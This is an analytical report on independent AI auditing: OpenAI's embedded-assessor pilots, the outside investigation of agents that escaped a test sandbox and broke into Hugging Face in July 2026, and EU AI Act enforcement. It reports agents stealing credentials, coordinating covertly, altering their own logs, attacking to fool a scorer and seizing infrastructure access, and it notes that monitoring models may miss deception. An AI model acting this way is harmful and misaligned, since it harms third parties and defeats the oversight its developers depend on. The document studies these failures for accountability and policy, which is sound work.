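Regulators and inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The idea gained ground in AI after the Hugging Face incident, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

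| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
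| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |

The assessors can study things that outsiders could not check from any system card, but each has a narrow assignment. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third is especially hard to confirm. Suppose OpenAI's agents had produced a million transcripts and Apollo read a random 10,000 without finding an attempt. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 attempts in the million. It could be higher if Apollo missed any attempts in the transcripts it read.

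Charnock and colleagues favour working on site because a company can show more sensitive systems to people who use its devices and cannot easily take files away. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit Transluce says that OpenAI will provide devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and that Transluce staff may use some of their own tools. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but a company that supervises its assessors' activity could see which files they open and guess what they suspect. The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might have learned what employees discuss among themselves. NPR called this a glaring omission and quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who doubted that people without Slack could really count as employees.

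**Disputes.** Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it may also approach directly. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to grant any request for relevant information or give a specific reason for refusing. They would also like unresolved dangers to go eventually to a government body. Under OpenAI's terms, the final decision stays within OpenAI, although Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

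**Talking to staff.** According to NPR, OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may speak to. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee with a serious worry may not want her employer to know she has raised it. The letter from Korbak and colleagues about their dismissals adds to this concern, because Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI may have had other reasons for dismissing him, but colleagues could still conclude that working closely with assessors is risky.

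Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer in conversation may be mistaken or describe a system that no longer exists. But if an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a weekend and nobody kept the logs, Apollo would have no second source, and readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

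**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Such rules are useful because the same few people tend to work for both developers and assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed employees, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. But a company could use this screening to keep out a troublesome assessor, so it would help if assessors reported how many of their staff OpenAI had rejected and on which grounds.

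**Publication.** OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo says OpenAI may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, but under its agreement it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to examine those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can act on problems in internal models even if the public never hears about them.

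These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and METR is for now assigned to a single training run, although it can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because the assessors are credible and their questions are worthwhile, but he insisted that it does not fulfil the pledge. His assessment seems fair. The assessors have much of the non-public information that AAL-2 calls for, but not the view of the company as a whole that it also requires.

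Another weakness is that the pilots are short. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change quickly. Transluce's six-week pilot will cover a few tests in December and January. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

### Making a confidential audit useful to other people

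A hospital deciding whether to use a model cannot inspect OpenAI's training transcripts and has no reason to. It wants to know whether a competent assessor has examined the model, what she found, and how far to trust her findings. If she reports only that she "reviewed the model and found no major concerns", the hospital can't tell whether she spent an afternoon using the API or four months examining the training data.

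An audit card addresses this by setting out the circumstances of an audit in a standard form. Goyal and colleagues describe it as a proposal, by Leon Staufer and others in 2025, to standardise reporting that includes the level and type of access. Transluce plans to document its own conditions with a similar standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. A short card for its pilot might look like this:

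| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How well do OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Models | A handful, including at least one that is internal only |
| Other access | Raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from past runs, safety case documents |
| Time | Six weeks on site |
| Requests refused | Transluce's report will list these |
| Payment | None; OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace |
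| Limits on publication | Possible redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Who receives the full findings | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

A reader with no technical training could learn from this card that a clean public report would not cover OpenAI's internal-only models. A card should also state when its conclusions stop applying. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for every finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically if one of them fails. For instance, a finding about a monitor might lapse when the company replaces the model that runs it.

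If the company removes material, the assessor can add a redaction summary. The summary needs to say whether the missing material changed her conclusions and whether readers can still judge those conclusions for themselves. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitor misses 30% of planted attacks, and the company removes the number and the description of the attacks. She may still be confident that the monitor is weak, but readers have to take her word for it. Apollo's agreement lets it explain both effects. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

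*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a common structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text, while others would get a summary or a redacted version. A common structure would make a narrow scope harder to hide. Charnock and colleagues would add a published reply from the developer stating which recommendations it will adopt and how, followed by regular progress reports. Customers could then find out whether the company had fixed the weak monitor, which probably matters more to them than the original percentage.

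### Who pays, who sets the questions and who can stop publication

Standard reports have limited value if the assessor depends on the company being assessed. Payment is the most obvious form of dependence, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI for its pilot. METR says AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them for its research. This is less worrying than a fee, but an assessor whose research relies on free use of the newest models would still be worse off if a company stopped cooperating.

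Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer looking for independent evidence should give more weight to the other three.

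*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects several proposed remedies, including paying for audits from public or pooled funds and having a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them. Rotation would keep an assessor from growing too comfortable with one company, but a new team might spend the first weeks of a six-week assessment learning how the company's systems work. Pooled funding doesn't have this drawback. If every frontier developer paid into a fund and an independent body chose the assessors, no developer could punish a critical report by hiring someone else next time.

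A company can influence an assessment's result even if it pays nothing, because it usually helps decide what the assessor looks at. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as ways to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, so the assessments start from claims someone has already made. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

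A company knows many of its own weaknesses, so its suggestions are useful, but it is unlikely to point out those it has overlooked or would rather not discuss. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors define their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. A simple compromise would be to reserve part of every assessment, perhaps a quarter of the time, for questions the company has not approved in advance.

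The power to stop publication matters most to outsiders. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew to allow for it. The right of Apollo and Transluce to write their own conclusions is an improvement on that arrangement.

Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", and almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information and that the assessor keep editorial control. OpenAI's principles also give companies time to fix problems before publication. A delay with a fixed end is justified for a security flaw that attackers could exploit.

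A company's veto over publication does the most damage when nobody knows that an assessment took place. Suppose readers think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that assessors reach the right verdict 80% of the time. If a favourable report appears, readers can be 80% confident that the model is safe. If no report appears, but readers know that an assessment finished and that the company suppresses every unfavourable report, they can infer that the verdict was unfavourable and lower their confidence to 20%. If they never heard of the assessment, their confidence stays at 50%. Assessors should therefore insist on the right to announce, before they begin, what they will examine and when they expect to report, as Transluce did in November.

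## What outside investigators could check after the Hugging Face break-in

Three months before it announced those pilots, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its agents. In July 2026, agents running on two of its models escaped from their isolated test environment onto the internet while the company was measuring how well the models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

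Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both their findings and the gaps in their evidence, so the investigation is a good test of the five questions.

### What the investigators agreed to

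On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

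Everything else was outside the investigators' scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. OpenAI agreed to let them publish an outline of their scope and terms, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information.

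METR had published its own standard for such investigations the day before. The table compares what the investigators got with what METR asked for, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents |
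| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had also said that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. Its most serious limitation was that the investigators couldn't use the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would do something worse in slightly different situations. Someone could still run those experiments later, in a much more secure environment, if OpenAI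 keeps the model.

### How 80 transcripts became 1,300

Part of the record may no longer exist. The agents had communicated by leaving notes in a software library that OpenAI ran for them. OpenAI replaced that system on 6 July, after an earlier security problem, and told the investigators that the replacement had erased the old messages. But OpenAI wrote in its incident report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so a copy may survive. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

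There was plenty of material for the following week, but the investigators at first received only a small part of it. OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 when they asked for a broader set. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

The investigators needed a second record to find out which transcripts were missing, so they used the new message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of those 15. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter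 of them. It estimated that the 285 or so transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had therefore drafted two versions of their report without seeing most of what the agents did. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI searched the transcripts of that week's tests for mentions of the main message board and handed over every match from the two models.

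Once they had about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to an agent but not a particular action. They could not match the last one to either. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts ended early and others lost stretches when the agent's computer was reset.

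These figures are approximate because they come from a sample of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the 93 exact matches is about 86% to 97%. The investigators also estimated the losses from resets by a separate method and got 3–4%, which is consistent with the sample.

Both lists, however, would miss an agent that joined the attack without using the main board, because it would have left no message to trace and OpenAI's search would not have found its transcript. Agents did communicate in other places, including on outside services, although the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI also supplied both lists. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not have ruled it out.

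Hugging Face's logs are a better second record of the agents' actions because OpenAI had no control over them. According to The Decoder, they showed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. They also helped establish who was responsible. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face which stolen credentials it had found among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues used the two companies' timelines for some technical details, and their transcripts agreed with Hugging Face's date for locking the agents out. A future investigation could compare the victim's logs with the transcripts action by action.

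That would require accurate times, which these transcripts lacked. They showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said that limits on time and computing prevented it from reconstructing when the actions happened, although it retrieved 20 of the times as a check. The investigators estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

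The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' understanding as well as their confidence. They had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, but they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given orders to many others. They also learned that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had altered. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

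### More text than three people could read

The three investigators had nearly all the transcripts, but they couldn't read them all in the six days they had. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read 1,300 of them, and three people would need almost 22 years.

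They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. They found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent actually alerted one.

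The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches, including the one on how the agents had organised themselves into teams.

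GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as routine. The analysis agent failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

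The investigators did not catch the model lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had lied, which seriously weakens the findings about deception. If the searches found few attempts to deceive people, that could mean there were few, or that the model excused or overlooked some. The counts of messages and agents are more reliable because they depend less on the model's judgement of other agents' motives.

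Future investigators could measure how often the model misses deception by planting known examples in copies of the transcripts and counting how many it reports. They could also repeat the most important searches with a model from another developer. OpenAI would understandably not want to send its models' private reasoning to a rival, but it could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers.

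### What OpenAI, the investigators and the public could see

On 26 August, OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on the incident. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

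| Material | OpenAI | The investigators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, 7–13 July | Those that survive | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Up to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, and paraphrases |
| The message board | The full copy, about 20 million files and folders | The 1.2 million entries that agents used for messages and files | Counts, charts and examples |
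| The research model | Holds it, but has locked it away | Could not query it | A general description |
| Training runs | Reviewed them, along with millions of other model transcripts | Out of scope | OpenAI's summary and some charts |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, to 19 July | Investigated them | Mostly out of scope | OpenAI's short account |
| OpenAI's response | Has the alerts, messages and staff | Out of scope | OpenAI's chronology |

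The outside report changed the public explanation of the attack. Journalists had thought that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. But the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* is partly a correction of its earlier account.

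OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' explanation is more convincing, since the agents had confirmed their method before the attack began and had little need to steal solutions they could already produce. Readers can't determine which explanation is right because they don't have the transcripts.

The reports also differ on how reliable the records are. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while the investigators found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if they refer to different logs. An auditor would need to know which logs OpenAI means, because a company can't rely on monitoring that uses altered logs.

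Both reports say that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add the question of how the test influenced the agents. It is a fair question, but the answer makes the incident look more like the product of a faulty test. The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have behaved as badly elsewhere.

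For events before and after that week, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account. According to the company's chronology, which is unflattering, agents began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board in May, and an internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

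Some employees had read the record and understood part of it, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't get it in a form that led them to do so. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But the investigators could not find out who had seen the warnings or why the tests continued, and a board or regulator would probably want to know those things first.

OpenAI also reports that the safeguards in its products can make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer. This claim matters most to customers, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the investigators did not check it. OpenAI hired other outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Those experts worked in support of OpenAI's lawyers, so their role differed from that of investigators who publish their own conclusions.

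Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and any real examples of the agents' messages. Hugging Face's report on the same attack was slightly shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. A security engineer at another company could probably learn more from Hugging Face's report about how to recognise a similar attack.

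### How independent the investigation was

Some readers praised the investigators but objected to calling their work independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed on the questions and kept the right to remove material, and it will decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. These critics also thought the team was far too small and that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that air-accident investigators have.

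Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejects the usual defence of such limits, which is that they protect intellectual property. Outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers have the same concern, and she thinks AI companies could allow it too.

Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by inviting them in during a live investigation.

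To their credit, the investigators disclosed that they made some changes of emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments, but readers still can't tell which judgements those comments influenced. According to the redaction summary on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes, but that doesn't cover changes of emphasis and tone. The investigators could have listed the passages they changed at OpenAI's suggestion, or given both versions of the report to another outside body.

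The case for preserving voluntary access is stronger than critics allow, because the investigators' access grew. On 3 August they asked for much broader data, but offered to finish with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, which was quicker. The investigators' next draft said that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity, and within a week OpenAI had confirmed this and offered a nearly complete set. The investigators had no formal right to data, so being able to say publicly what they had not seen was probably more useful to them than any such right.

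But access was voluntary and stayed within the limits OpenAI had accepted at the start. OpenAI gave the investigators more transcripts from the same week, but not permission to examine the following week, when agents gained administrator control of part of its own research infrastructure. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. A company with more to hide could have set the same terms and refused the second and third visits, or invited no investigators at all.

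Politicians have tried to get further answers. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, due by 1 October, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. According to Fortune (2026), two members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators also excluded the question of a wider pattern, so the outsiders who had read the transcripts couldn't answer it either.

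## What European regulators receive and can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. A company can leave a letter from members of Congress unanswered, but since 2 August 2026 it has risked a fine for ignoring a demand from the Commission.

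The Act requires companies to give different information to different readers, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission released in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

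### One form, three readers

The Code's Model Documentation Form contains some of the same information as a model card, but the public has no right to see it. Tick boxes beside each item show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or the companies that build their own products on the model.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
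|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, licence, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices in training, and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing operations used in training | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Order of magnitude, such as 10²⁵ | No |

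The developer gives companies building on the model the information meant for them without waiting for a request, along with technical instructions for using the model. If these companies need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer has 14 days to supply it. The developer keeps the information meant for regulators on file until the AI Office asks for it, and national authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

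This division is sensible because a firm making software for hospitals needs to know what the licence permits, but has little use for the model's electricity consumption. The rounding is harder to defend because the strictest rules apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a national authority that sees only "10²⁵" can't tell whether a model exceeds that threshold.

Signatories must keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release and protect it from unintended changes. These requirements do little to prevent deliberate changes while the developer holds the only copy, so documents it has already filed are safer. Developers file them through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their integrity, authenticity and confidentiality.

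The public gets a summary of the training data that lists the main data collections and gives an overview of the rest, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. In March 2026 an official said that larger companies had hesitated to share information, including this mandatory summary, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

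Model developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In between, the EU amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and included a postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards for these systems were late. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act marks no change to the articles on information requests, evaluations and fines for model developers.

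The postponement mostly affects national authorities, which need the form mainly to check high-risk systems built on someone else's model. Under the original *Article 75*, an authority that couldn't get the information on its own could ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office had to pass on any relevant information within 30 days. The amended article also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of many systems whose maker developed the underlying model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

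### What developers of the riskiest models send unasked

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate other models as posing it. Once a developer knows it is developing such a model, it must notify the Commission. A developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter also gives the AI Office two documents without being asked.

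The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. The AI Office receives it within five business days after the company confirms it. The Model Report applies the framework to one model. It describes the tests and safeguards, gives the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The company should send both documents unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

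Signatories must cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company chooses how much risk it will accept, but it must set measurable limits in advance. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic left its biology threshold unstated, though the AI Office may be the only outsider that learns that threshold.

Signatories must publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can skip the summary of a Model Report if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market, and it can remove sensitive details from any summary it publishes. Since the company makes the first judgement about how safe its model is, it largely decides whether the public sees a summary.

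Signatories also report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the break-in counts as a serious breach, OpenAI's first report was due by about 25 July.

This schedule has a gap for models that are never released. The AI Office may know from a notification that such a model exists, but the deadline for a Model Report depends on a release date, so the report never comes due. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

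### From a question to a fine

The Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in steps.

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough.
2. The Commission requests documents, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
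3. The AI Office evaluates the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.
4. The Commission orders the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains.
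5. The Commission fines the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine whether a company breaks the safety rules, refuses access to a model or gives a misleading answer. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company therefore can't count on a smaller fine if it hides evidence of a serious breach, though it may still hope to avoid detection.

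In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. This power is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

### Access that no assessor has negotiated

For an evaluation, the same regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights and source code, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. On paper, these terms are much better than those of OpenAI's pilots.

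The Commission had less leverage before August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. A developer that stalled in the same way today could be fined for it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. The independence rule is a good one, but it could exclude some of the most experienced people. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, and the Commission will have to decide whether an unpaid agreement about access compromises an assessor's independence as much as a fee would.

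Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviewing employees or searching offices. The Commission can ask in writing who saw the warnings about OpenAI's agents in May and June, and it can request the messages. But the company's lawyers may answer, and their letter is less likely than a conversation with an engineer to reveal something the Commission hadn't thought to ask about.

### What the Commission has to keep secret

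Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* states that regulators must secure the data they collect and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the original purpose.

These rules remove much of the usual excuse for withholding records, fear of rivals, because officials are legally bound to protect training methods disclosed to them. But if the AI Office deletes one model's test results after closing a case, as the deletion rule requires, it may have to request them again to see whether the next model is worse.

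Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone to judge the AI Office. Outside researchers have no right to these files under the Act, although the EU's platform law gives them access to platform data. The Commission could still publish a short statement after each evaluation, giving the question, the level of access and whether the answers were adequate. This would reveal no trade secrets, and customers would at least know that an evaluation had taken place.

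### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026) and mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions.

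On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The AI Office still needed to use its powers, which suggests that voluntary disclosure may not give regulators enough information.

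In November the Commission requested more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By then, five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, during which OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

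Both companies have signed the Code, as have Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests. Regulators can reasonably ask more of a company that has promised less, but the summer's incidents are a reason not to ask much less of the signatories.

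### Does the Act cover a test that went wrong?

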